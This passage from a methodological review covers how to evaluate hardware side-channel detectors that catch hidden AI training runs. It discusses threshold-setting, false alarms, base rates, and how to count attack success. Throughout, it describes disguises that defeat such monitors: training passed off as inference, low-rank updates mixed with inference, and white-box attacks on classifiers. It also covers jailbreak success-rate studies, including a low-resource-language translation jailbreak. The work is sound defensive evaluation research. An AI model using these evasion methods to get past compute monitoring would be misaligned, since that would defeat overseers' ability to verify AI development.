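| 3 | Training presented as inference | 2 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
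| 4, one GPU | Combined methods | 3 | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Training spread across chips | 4 | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Designed with access to the classifier | 2 | Not measured | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The baseline classifier was trained only on undisguised work. Rahman and Tajdari did not test it on the fifth round's disguises, but they guess that an attacker with access to its internals would cut its detection rate to between 0 and 20%.

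The column for the previous round's classifier comes closest to an adaptive test, because it is the only one in which the attacker moves last in every round, looking for weaknesses after the classifier is finished. The low end of each range matters most, since an operator would pick the disguise that works. In the fifth round, the classifier detected all of the training hidden by some white-box disguises but missed up to 94% of the training hidden by others.

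The classifier's lowest detection rate rose from 6% in the first round to 20%, 48% and then 71% in the fourth, by which time it had also reached 100% on every disguise it had seen. In the fifth round, the attacker gained access to the classifier's internals and the lowest rate fell back to 6%, which the earlier improvement did not predict. Each round used different disguises, so the earlier rise may partly reflect weaker ideas from the attacker.

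The 6% rate is only the worst that these attackers found. Rahman and Tajdari designed the classifier and the disguises themselves, and Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence find it difficult to attack it wholeheartedly. The two researchers also limited the attacker to changes made in ordinary machine-learning software, and they say an operator who wrote lower-level code for the chip might do better.

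Carlini and colleagues call it dangerous to test a defence on the attacks used to train it, because the defence can overfit to those attacks. The column of 100% scores therefore shows only that the telemetry contains enough information to tell these disguises from permitted work, given labelled examples. A regulator would get such examples only by inventing the disguise itself or by catching someone who used it.

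### What the held-out figures measure

For the last column, Rahman and Tajdari removed one family at a time from the training data and tested the hardened classifier on the omitted family. The white-box disguises in this test were aimed at the fourth round's classifier. The defender then retrained, and the attacker had no chance to adapt. The 43–87% therefore measures how well training on other disguises prepares a classifier for an unfamiliar one, not how well the hardened classifier resists an attacker who has studied it.

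A simple disguise from the first round, designed without access to the classifier's internals, had a held-out detection rate of 59.1%, compared with 87.4% for one of the two families designed with full access. This suggests that the held-out rates measure how much a disguise resembles the others in the training data, rather than the classifier's resistance to skilled attackers.

Transfer is still worth measuring because an operator without a copy of the detector may well invent something new, and the held-out rate is a reasonable guide to what would happen then. That rate averaged 92.2% over all 20 families, or 95.2% without the two white-box families. The two ends of the fifth round's range are also averages, 42.6% over three variants and 87.4% over eight, so the rate for individual variants may have been below 43%.

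These figures are less reliable than they look, for two reasons. The main text describes training on every other family, while the appendix describes training only on families from the same and earlier rounds. If the main text is correct, the classifier tested on a first-round disguise had already learned from four later rounds. Rahman and Tajdari also added some of the new features because of a disguise that had fooled an earlier classifier, so the features reflect knowledge of that disguise even when it is left out of the training data.

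The division into families also affects how much a test on a left-out family shows. The four multi-GPU families are largely variations on the third round's training-as-inference disguises, and the classifier caught 99.6–100% of each when that family alone was left out of training. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between chips. That may be right, but the classifier could also have done well because it had trained on similar disguises. Leaving out all the related families at once would help separate the two explanations.

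From these results, Rahman and Tajdari conclude that "other white-box attacks are much less effective" against a hardened classifier. Testing that would require a sixth round in which the attacker is given the hardened version. As future work, they propose more white-box rounds to learn whether resistance grows or whether an attacker with access can always win.

### A repair made after the failure

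In their September 2026 study, Gargiulo and Kulp tested unfamiliar disguises separately from unfamiliar AI models. Their 930 ordinary five-second recordings cover inference and three kinds of training on 17 families of language model, plus 25 kinds of non-AI work, with ten recordings of each. Another 680 recordings cover four disguises on the same 17 families. They trained the two-stage forest in three ways, on ordinary recordings alone, with three of the four disguises added, and with all four disguises added but some model families left out.

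| Disguise | Ordinary recordings only | Unseen disguise | Unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered parameter updates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Low-rank training mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The same, after an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

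Each range is a 95% interval for the detection rate across the model families. Low-rank training (LoRA) adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so its updates are short.

For that last disguise, the forest performed much worse when the disguise was new than when the model was new. Gargiulo and Kulp draw the same conclusion. A paper that tests its detector only on unseen models therefore omits the harder test. No column combines a new disguise with a new model, though a real operator might well use both.

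These are held-out strategy tests, and Gargiulo and Kulp do not present them as a comprehensive test against an adversary. The forest computes its features over the whole five-second recording, so a short update barely changes them. But the update still leaves its usual dip in the current, with most of the dip's energy at low frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that changes the forest's label from inference to training if the recording contains such a dip, which raised detection from 48–88% to 98–100%.

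They set the rule's threshold using only the ordinary recordings, not the disguised ones (see the appendix). They chose the smallest value at which the rule relabelled no inference or non-AI recording as training. This guaranteed that the rule added no false alarms on these recordings, so they also recalibrated the threshold on some of the ordinary recordings and counted false alarms on the rest. The false-alarm rate rose by 0.6, 2.5 and 1.4 percentage points for the three versions of the detector, in the order of the table's columns.

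That work is careful, but it holds out less than it seems to. The forest was not trained on the disguise, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule knowing which disguise had got through, and they measured the rule's success on recordings of that same disguise.

A repair like this can still be informative. The rule shows that the current probe's recordings contained evidence of these short updates, which the forest's features had missed, so a verifier need not buy a better sensor. It also shows that one simple test works across 17 model families. It is unknown how well the repaired detector would work against an operator who knows about the rule. The five-round contest gives reason for caution, because the telemetry classifier that missed up to 94% of the disguised training had just been repaired and had perfect scores on everything it had seen.

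Hardening a detector can have side effects that don't appear in the data used to develop it. On Kimpson's new recordings, the forest that Gargiulo and Kulp had hardened with disguised examples caught all three runs of training hidden beside inference, including the one that the unhardened forest missed. But it also flagged every window of permitted prefill as training, while the unhardened forest flagged only 2.4%. The two studies used different recording equipment and workloads, which may partly explain these results.

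### Checking that the attack works

An attack may fail because the detector is good or because the tester carried it out badly. Carlini and colleagues recommend sanity checks to tell these cases apart, and most also apply to side channels.

Testers can check an attack by removing its limits. An attacker who can change an image without restriction can turn it into a plain grey square, so an unlimited attack must always succeed. If it doesn't, the tester has made a mistake. The equivalent for hidden training is to let the operator give up more of the training until none is left. The machine then runs only permitted work, so the detection rate must fall to the false-alarm rate. If it stays high, the detector is responding to something else, such as the day of the recording. Carlini and colleagues want the published curve of attack success against attack strength to extend to complete success.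 In the data-centre study by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector caught every trace for five of the eight disguises at every strength they tried, so the curves for those five do not show where detection would begin to fail.

**A disguise should at least beat a poor detector.** Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises against two simple detectors that look for a rhythm at a fixed frequency, and seven of them hid a large share of the training. Catching those seven is therefore evidence of the better detector's strength, but catching the eighth is not, because it hid nothing from any detector. Four of Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families have the same weakness, because the baseline classifier caught 99–100% of them before any hardening. Without those four, the average held-out detection rate drops from 92.2% to 90.2%.

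A tester should try each disguise at increasing strengths and, for each strength, report the best result achieved at or below it. In the data-centre simulations, one kind of disguise hid 24% of windows at one strength but only 12% at a greater one. With 200 traces at each setting, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A stronger disguise can be easier to notice, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the simulation is wrong. But an operator who can use the stronger disguise can also choose the weaker one, so the tester should report 24% at both strengths.

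An attacker who can see inside the detector should do at least as well as one who can't, and extra effort should eventually stop improving the results. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an automated attack to see whether the success rate changes. By that standard, the search in the data-centre study was unfinished, because one more attempt raised the share of hidden windows from 55% to 73%.

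Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on a deliberately broken model. A tester could give the attacker a copy of the detector with a planted blind spot and see whether the attacker finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) develops a test of whether an attack is powerful enough to be informative. The test is designed mainly for one common type of image classifier, and it could have exposed weak evaluations in 11 of 13 published defences that other researchers later broke. All 13 were known failures, so the count does not measure how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. Passing the test also does not prove that an attack is strong enough.

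Successful attacks need a check as well, because almost any disguise will seem to work against a broken detector. When Kimpson deliberately gave a signature check a faulty reference, it raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working. But it flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training, while the working version flagged 100%. A tester can avoid this mistake by running the detector on undisguised training as a positive control before counting any evasions.

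## Thresholds, false alarms and the recordings behind them

A detector that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero, but it also flags all permitted work. An evasion rate is therefore informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The invented detector with three threshold settings missed from 25% to 85% of disguised windows, depending on the threshold, so an author could report only the most favorable figure.

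Published evasion rates often come without a false-alarm rate. Rahman and Tajdari give one for their main classifier, but not for the other versions used in their held-out strategy tests. They also point out that a user can move the threshold without retraining. Doing so would change the evasion rate from the published one. A regulator might tolerate many false alarms to catch more hidden training, while a cloud company would probably choose a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

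### Setting the threshold

A detector's score has no natural unit, so a tester has to look at permitted work to see which scores are unusual. The tester first decides what false-alarm rate *α* is tolerable, then scores a set of permitted recordings and puts the threshold at the value that a share *α* of them exceed. In Kimpson's signature check, the threshold is

*τ* = the (1 − *α*) quantile of { *s*(*x*) : *x* in *D* },

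where *D* is a set of windows of declared work and *s*(*x*) is the score of window *x*. Kimpson chose *α* = 5%, and *D* held 340 windows, so 17 of them scored above the threshold. No forbidden work enters the calculation, which means that a verifier can set the threshold without guessing what disguises an operator will use.

In their study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues used the same rule with *α* = 1%. They had no formula for how their score behaves on permitted work, so they scored simulated traces of a data centre with inference in place of the main training run, which gave a threshold of about 0.91. They note that a real verifier would need recordings known to be free of training, or artificial ones generated from the observed trace. The first option is difficult because someone must establish that no training took place, which is what the detector is meant to determine.

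Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, set out what a threshold of this kind can guarantee. Suppose the verifier has set aside *n* permitted recordings, and *k* of them score at least as high as a new recording. The new recording gets the value

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *n*),

and the detector flags it if *p* is at most *α*. If the new recording is permitted work, and is an independent draw from the same source as the other *n*, the chance of a false alarm is at most *α*. This holds for any scoring model, good or bad, as long as the *n* recordings played no part in fitting it.

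With 400 recordings and *α* = 1%, the detector flags a new recording only if three or fewer of the 400 score at least as high. The smallest possible *p* is 1/401, or about 0.25%, so the detector would never flag anything if *α* were set lower than that. A verifier who wants a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 permitted recordings.

The condition most likely to fail is that the recordings are independent draws from the same source. Windows from one run resemble each other more than they resemble windows from another day, so Kimpson's 340 windows, which came from only two runs, carry much less information than 340 separate runs would. When Kimpson resampled whole runs instead of single windows, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, compared with the value of 0.629 that was used.

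The actual false-alarm rate can also be far from *α*. Kimpson aimed for 5%, but on the test day the signature check flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. The idle chip had scored unusually high on the day of the threshold recordings, so nearly all of the 17 windows above the threshold were idle ones, and the threshold was higher than it would have been with decode windows alone. Authors should therefore report both the intended and measured false-alarm rates beside the evasion rate.

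### Why one set of recordings is not enough

A detector needs three sets of permitted recordings: one to fit the model, one to set the threshold and one to measure the false-alarm rate.

The first two must be separate because a model learns chance details of the recordings it is fitted to, so it tends to score them as more normal than fresh recordings of the same work. A threshold based on those scores would be too low, and the detector would raise more false alarms in use than the verifier planned for.

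The second and third sets must be separate because the threshold-setting recordings have a false-alarm rate of *α* by construction. Counting the flags among them only checks that the quantile was calculated correctly. Thummala and colleagues divided 2,000 power recordings of clean firmware into 1,600 for fitting and 400 for setting the threshold and tuning the model. They describe no third set. They measured a 93.2% detection rate on tampered firmware not used for fitting or tuning, but they chose the accompanying 1% false-alarm rate when they set the threshold.

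The extra rule that Gargiulo and Kulp added to their detector caused new false alarms only on recordings they had not used for tuning.

Mistakes of this kind are common in computer security. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences. They found at least some "data snooping", where a model benefits from data it would not have in practice, in 73% of the papers. Setting a threshold on the test data is a special case of data snooping, and one of the easier ones to prevent. The researchers often could not tell whether a paper had made this mistake, because it did not describe how the system was tuned. They recommend splitting off the test data early in collection and storing it separately until the final evaluation.

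### Why most alarms can be false

The practical effect of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on how rare the forbidden activity is. Suppose a buyer screens 100,000 microcontrollers with the detector built by Thummala and colleagues, and one device in 1,000 contains tampered firmware. We have to assume a rate of tampering because nobody knows the true figure.

- Of the 100 tampered devices, the detector flags about 93.
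- Of the 99,900 clean devices, it flags 999.
- Of the roughly 1,092 alarms, 93 are true, or about 8.5%.

In general, if *π* is the share of devices with tampered firmware (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*π d* / (*π d* + (1 − *π*) *f*).

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision is usually much higher in the laboratory than at the real base rate, because testers include far more forbidden work than an inspector would meet. In this study, half of the recordings in the main set came from tampered firmware.

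The table applies the formula to each type of tampering that Thummala and colleagues tested, at both of their thresholds.

| Tampering | Detected at 1% false alarms | Alarms that are true | Detected at 5% false alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four changes in one firmware | 93.2% | 8.5% | 97.1% | 1.9% |
| Malicious code that waits for a trigger | 100% | 9.1% | 100% | 2.0% |
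| Added delay | 99.8% | 9.1% | 99.8% | 2.0% |
| One flipped bit in the output | 52.6% | 5.0% | 70.1% | 1.4% |
| Hidden backdoor command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, the second threshold catches about four more of the 100 tampered devices than the first, but produces 3,996 more false alarms. At the first threshold, detecting every tampered device would raise the share of true alarms only from 8.5% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 16%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, and the 400 recordings used to set the threshold are too few to support a rate that low.

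*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for intrusions on computer networks. In its example, a small office produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would react to an alarm.

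Whether 8.5% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Thummala and colleagues designed their detector as a middle tier between quick electrical tests and expensive laboratory work, and it is useful for that purpose. It cuts 100,000 devices down to 1,092, and a flagged device is 85 times as likely as an unscreened one to contain tampered firmware. But they say the laboratory methods take days to weeks per device. Even at one day each, a laboratory examining one device at a time would need about three years to clear the alarms.

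The calculation also wrongly treats the published rates as rates per device. All the recordings came from a single microcontroller in a single session, so 93.2% is the share of recordings from one chip that the detector flagged. The detector might always or never flag a clean chip that differs slightly from that one, so the actual number of false alarms could be far above or below 999.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate. If one device in 100 had been altered, about 48% of alarms would be true, and if one in 10,000 had been, fewer than 1% would be. The base rate is especially hard to guess in arms-control monitoring because it depends on what operators decide to do, which may depend partly on how good the detector is. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. That seems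 the right way to treat an alarm when the share of true alarms is unknown.

### A signature check with a complete reference

Kimpson's November 2026 study shows how much depends on which recordings are permitted. It uses 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from 62 runs on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. All the AI work comes from one small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson divided the runs by day.

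| Set | When recorded | Runs | Hours | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Days before the test day | 35 | 9.1 | Fitting the signature check to declared work, and measuring detection of disguised training |
| Test | One day | 21 | 12.9 | Measuring false alarms and running the detector continuously |
| Calibration | The day after the test day | 6 | 1.4 | Setting the threshold from one run of decode and one of idle |

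The model is an isolation forest, a collection of 500 decision trees that split the data at random. A window unlike the rest is usually isolated after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 windows of declared work, half of them decode, a quarter prefill and a quarter idle. None of these windows contained training, disguised or otherwise, or work unrelated to AI.

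The recordings include five groups of disguised training. In one group, training takes turns with declared inference on the same GPU, and in another the two run side by side. The other three groups alter the timing or power of training that runs alone. The signature check flagged every window in the side-by-side group and at least 99.9% of windows in each of the other four, at the false-alarm rates given above.

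Kimpson also ran the detector continuously over the test day, which included 192 episodes of hidden training within declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson excluded four that were cut short by the end of a recording, and the detector caught the other 188. An alarm was already sounding when 47 of these began, and Kimpson counted them as caught only after checking that the detector was mostly quiet between episodes. The remaining 141 each triggered a new alarm.

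On that day's permitted work, the detector raised no alarms in about half an hour of decode and one in 8.35 hours of idle. Half an hour is too short to rule out a rate of several false alarms an hour on decode. The result did not depend on one particular threshold. When Kimpson varied *α* from 1% to 10%, the detector still caught all 188 episodes, with no alarms on decode and at most four on idle.

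Kimpson did not adapt any of the disguises to this detector, and all 188 episodes used one general kind of disguise, which alternates training with inference. The recordings also lack low-rank training mixed with inference, the disguise that reduced detection most in the two earlier studies of hidden training. Kimpson measured detection of the disguises before scoring the test day, so only the false-alarm rates and the continuous results come from recordings that could not have influenced the design.

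An adaptive operator might need to lower the scores only slightly to evade the detector. The lowest-scoring window in any side-by-side run was only 0.017 above the highest threshold that Kimpson got by resampling the two calibration runs.

### Loud and silent failures

The same detector can fail completely if its reference is incomplete. Kimpson distinguishes a loud failure, in which the detector raises alarms on declared work, which reveals a problem, from a silent one, in which it misses hidden training and raises no such alarms. The reference consists of the recordings used to fit the model and those used to set the threshold, and either set can be incomplete.

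To produce an obvious failure, Kimpson used only decode in both parts, as might happen if honest inspectors forgot to record the other declared work. The model had not been trained on idle chips, so it gave idle windows high scores. The detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day. It also flagged 100% of the side-by-side training, but this is little evidence that it can detect training, because it flagged idle chips as well. Of the 188 hidden episodes, 164 began while an alarm was already on.

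A tester who counted only how often alarms started could miss even this failure. Alarms started only four times in 8.35 hours of idle time, or about once every two hours. The idle time consisted of four runs, so probably one alarm started near the beginning of each run and never stopped. Reports of false alarms per hour should also give the share of time spent in alarm.

Constant alarms on an idle chip would annoy everyone involved, and an obvious repair is to record some idle time and raise the threshold until the alarms stop. Kimpson tested almost exactly this, by adding idle recordings to the threshold set but not to the fit. The failure then became silent, for the following reason:

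1. The model still knew only decode, so idle windows still scored high.
2. Half of the threshold set now consisted of these high-scoring windows.
3. The rule allows only 5% of the threshold set to score above the threshold, so the threshold had to rise until it lay among the idle scores.
4. Hidden training looked less strange to this model than an idle chip did, so it scored below the new threshold.

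The detector missed all 188 episodes. It raised no alarms on decode or idle, so it would rank above the working version if judged only by false-alarm rate.

| Work in the fit | Work in the threshold set | Threshold | Side-by-side training flagged | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 100% | All 188 caught | One in 8.8 hours |
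| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | 164 began during an alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | All 188 missed | None |

The second and third rows differ only in the idle recordings in the threshold set. Adding these would seem careful, since they were honest recordings of permitted work. The correct fix is to add idle recordings to the fitting data too, using different recordings for fitting and for setting the threshold.

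One missing workload can also hide another. Both faulty versions left prefill out of the fit. The second row's detector flagged every prefill window, so the verifier would have learned that prefill was missing. The third row's detector flagged none, because the idle recordings had raised the threshold above the prefill scores.

A milder form of the same effect occurs in the working detector, where high-scoring idle windows largely set the threshold. It does no harm there because the model is fitted on recordings that include idle ones, which keeps idle scores below training scores. A verifier could check for this problem by comparing the scores of each kind of work in the threshold set. If one kind supplies nearly all the highest scores, the threshold depends on how well the model fits that kind of work.

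If the reference omits a kind of declared work, the resulting false alarms appear only when that work runs. The test day contained no prefill, so leaving prefill out of the reference would have caused no false alarms that day. For the same reason, the complete detector has no independent false-alarm rate for prefill. It flagged one prefill window in 170, but the model had been fitted partly on those windows. Kimpson recommends testing a signature check on fresh recordings of every kind of declared work, as well as on new disguises.

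A reference contaminated with forbidden work can also fail silently, because contamination usually lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, as Bashari and colleagues show.

### Choosing positive controls

Undisguised training exposed the silent detector in the table, but it is an easy positive control because it scores well above declared work, while some disguised training scores only slightly above declared work. If a fault raises the threshold to between the scores of disguised and undisguised training, the detector flags the control but misses the disguised training. Kimpson found a faulty detector that flagged at least 99.66% of undisguised training, and so would have passed this check, but caught none of the windows in one run of training hidden beside inference.

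A control must therefore be about as hard to distinguish from declared work as the hidden training it represents. One easy control can show that a detector has stopped working altogether, but the verifier needs several controls at different distances from declared work to find a partial loss of sensitivity. Some of these should only just exceed the threshold when the detector is working properly. If the hardest control stops raising an alarm while the easy ones still do, the threshold has probably risen or the fit has changed.

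Signature checks are attractive mainly because the verifier needs no examples of forbidden work, but the verifier still has to produce realistic disguised training to test the detector. The verifier can only imitate disguises it knows about, so an operator who invents one closer to declared work than any of the controls could still evade a detector that passes every test.

If the verifier presents a control by playing a stored recording of training into the software, it checks the model and the threshold, but not the probe, the cable or the digitiser. Running real training on the monitored GPU checks the whole chain, but interrupts the operator's work. The operator would also have to be unable to predict when a control was coming, or it could leave the equipment alone during the check and interfere with it afterwards.

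## What an attack success rate measures

To measure an attack success rate, a tester disguises some forbidden runs, tests them against a working detector with a fixed threshold, and divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. "Success" and "attempt" can each be defined in several ways, so the same recordings can give quite different rates.

### What the number estimates

The fullest treatment of this problem comes from research on language models. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Papers often rank jailbreaks by success rate, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support these rankings, even when the arithmetic is right.

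An attack success rate is like a survival rate in a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these figures as evidence about future patients. Each figure estimates an unknown probability of survival, and calling the new treatment better means that its probability is higher. If one figure were for two-year survival and the other for three-year survival, adding more patients would not make the comparison fair.

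For an attack, the probability depends on three things:

- the success criterion, an exact rule for which outcomes count;
- the distribution of goals, meaning what attackers want to do and how often they want each thing;
- the conditions, such as the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

The tester must also choose how to combine several tries at the same goal. Once the tester has made these choices, the success rate estimates a single probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *α*. They argue that two rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing for the claim in question (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

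Attack success rates that are compared with each other sometimes measure different things. Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. They generated 392 responses to each request for the new jailbreak and judged the most promising, but generated only one response for the older jailbreak. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would contain at least one success 98% of the time, so the gap may come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues put plain requests to a language model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that makes its answers very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

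An attack success rate can also be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure whether the attack worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether the response was a specific and convincing answer. Of the 50 responses they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

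A tester who only wants to show that an attack is possible does not need to measure a success rate, because one undetected training run is enough to show it.

### Carrying the framework over to side channels

The three-part definition and both conditions apply to side-channel detectors with little change, but the details are different.

| | Jailbreak test | Side-channel test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The model gives a harmful answer | No alarm, and the hidden task gets done |
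| Goals | Harmful requests | Forbidden jobs, such as training models of various sizes |
| Conditions | Access to the model, its settings, number of tries | Knowledge of the detector, budget, number of tries, sensor, threshold |
| How the tester decides success | A person, a model or a keyword list reads the answer | The detector's log shows any alarm; a separate check shows whether the task was done |

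The tester has an advantage in the last row because whether a score crossed a threshold is a matter of record, while reasonable people disagree about whether a text is harmful. The only uncertainty about success is therefore in the other half of the criterion, whether the attacker achieved anything.

The conditions reported with an attack success rate should include the detector's threshold, because success rates measured at different false-alarm rates are not directly comparable.

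An attacker's goals need to be chosen as carefully in tests of side-channel detectors as in tests of language models. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests that another study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one request, might break them for seven, and clearly would not for two. The high success rate on these requests was therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe. The corresponding mistake in a side-channel test is to use jobs that nobody would need to hide. The proposed agreements on AI are mainly about very large training runs, but Gargiulo and Kulp trained models of 4 to 21 billion parameters on a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once. Their success rates estimate how often jobs of those sizes escape detection. Applying these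 rates to a run on thousands of chips requires a further argument that the larger job is at least as easy to detect.

Unlike a jailbreak, which changes only the wording of a request, a disguise changes the forbidden work itself. This can slow the work down, spoil it or prevent it, so an attack may evade the detector and still fail to achieve its purpose.

### Three rates from 200 runs

Suppose a tester picks 200 training jobs and runs each one twice, first openly and then in disguise. These numbers are invented.

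- The detector raises no alarm on 60 of the disguised runs.
- Of those 60, only 45 still produce a properly trained model. The disguise ruined the other 15.
- Of those 45, the detector had missed ten even without a disguise. It had caught all 190 of the other open runs.

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate | 60 / 200 = 30% | How often does a disguised run escape the alarm? |
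| Attack success rate | 45 / 200 = 22.5% | How often does the operator finish the hidden task without an alarm? |
| Success rate on jobs caught when undisguised | 35 / 190 = 18.4% | How often does the disguise save a job that the detector would otherwise have caught? |

All three figures are correct. Engineers improving the detector will probably want the 30%, because it includes every disguised run that the detector failed to flag. A regulator who wants to know how many hidden jobs of this kind would succeed should use the 22.5%. The 18.4% is the right figure for judging a disguise, because it measures only what the disguise contributes.

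Research on adversarial examples has the same ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack on an image often counts only if the classifier labelled the original image correctly, but that this requirement varies between papers.

The choice matters little when the detector catches nearly all undisguised jobs, as in the example, but it matters a great deal when the detector is poor. Kimpson's signature check with a faulty reference missed nearly all undisguised training, so even a disguise that did nothing would seem to work against it. Restricting the test to jobs the detector caught when they were undisguised would leave almost none, and the tester would notice the problem.

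Restricting the denominator also has a weakness. If the detector missed the ten open runs by chance, it might have missed ten different jobs in a second recording. Some of the 190 "caught" jobs would then be ones that the detector often misses even without the disguise, and counting those misses as successful attacks would overstate the disguise's effect. Recording each open job several times would show which misses are consistent.

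A tester can also change the rate by leaving out runs. Suppose another 20 disguised jobs had crashed before producing a usable recording. Dropping them gives 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, while counting them as failed attempts gives 45 out of 220, or 20.5%. If the disguise caused the crashes, the lower figure is the better estimate, because a real operator would have the same crashes. If the tester's own equipment caused them, dropping them is reasonable. In either case, the published result should give the number of crashed runs.

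### Did the hidden task get done?

The main studies of hidden training count a success whenever the detector misses the training, and measure the damage to the training separately or not at all. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, and they report the loss of speed separately. Rahman and Tajdari leave for future work the performance penalty of attacks that have access to the classifier. In the invented example, these studies would report the 30% rather than the 22.5%.

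It is defensible to report the evasion rate separately from whether the training got done, because "done" has no natural cut-off. A disguise might let training proceed at half speed, or produce a slightly worse model. To report a combined rate, the tester must decide how much loss the operator would accept, and readers may disagree. Separate reporting becomes a problem when someone quotes the evasion rate alone.

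The two criteria can give very different success rates, as the data-centre study by Kimpson and colleagues shows. In small-scale training experiments, the disguise that hid 73% of five-minute windows needed 93 to 267% more computation to bring the model to the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If success meant raising no alarm and reaching the same loss with at most 50% more computation, the success rate would be zero, because even the windows that escaped the detector would exceed that limit. An operator with plenty of spare chips might care only about avoiding the alarm, while one with a deadline would also care about the extra computation.

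Defining the attacker's task can be harder for tampered firmware. In the 1,000 backdoor recordings that Thummala and colleagues' detector missed, the backdoor code never ran. If the attacker's goal is to get a tampered chip past an inspection and use the backdoor later, all 1,000 recordings count as successes, provided the backdoor still works. But none counts even as an attempt if the attacker has to use the backdoor while the detector is monitoring the chip.

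Checking the task introduces errors of its own. Let TPR be the share of real successes that a check accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average, the measured rate is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two language models are equally vulnerable, with *α* = 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures from one model, but 76% and 16% from the other. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough. The judge has to make each kind of error equally often on both models, or the tester has to correct for the difference.

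The same thing could happen with two disguises. Suppose a tester counts the training as done if the optimizer update ran. A disguise that slows training would be judged correctly, but one that corrupts the updates would pass the check despite producing a useless model, so it would look more successful than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each attack method, and a side-channel tester should too. The tester can also use a better check than most jailbreak researchers have, because a trained model's loss is a number that can be compared with the loss of the same model trained openly.

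### Repeated attempts

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If each try has a 5% chance of success, 20 tries give a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming that every job is equally vulnerable. But if the detector always misses one job in 20 and never misses the other 19, the success rate is 5% whether the operator tries each job once or 20 times. A test with one try per job can't distinguish these two cases.

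In an intermediate case, half the jobs have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, and 20 tries give 44%. After *k* tries, the rate over many jobs is 1 minus the average of (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, where *p* is each job's chance per try. For a given average *p*, the rate is highest when all the jobs are equally vulnerable, and falls as they become more unequal.

Real targets do differ in this way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across requests usually approached 100% much more slowly, because a few requests had success rates per attempt close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, had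 no such requests, and its average rose much faster.

Spreading the same vulnerability over more targets has the opposite effect. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of a language model's answers, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% over most of the range, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose. Many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small chance on each try, which gave them a large chance of succeeding at least once over many tries.

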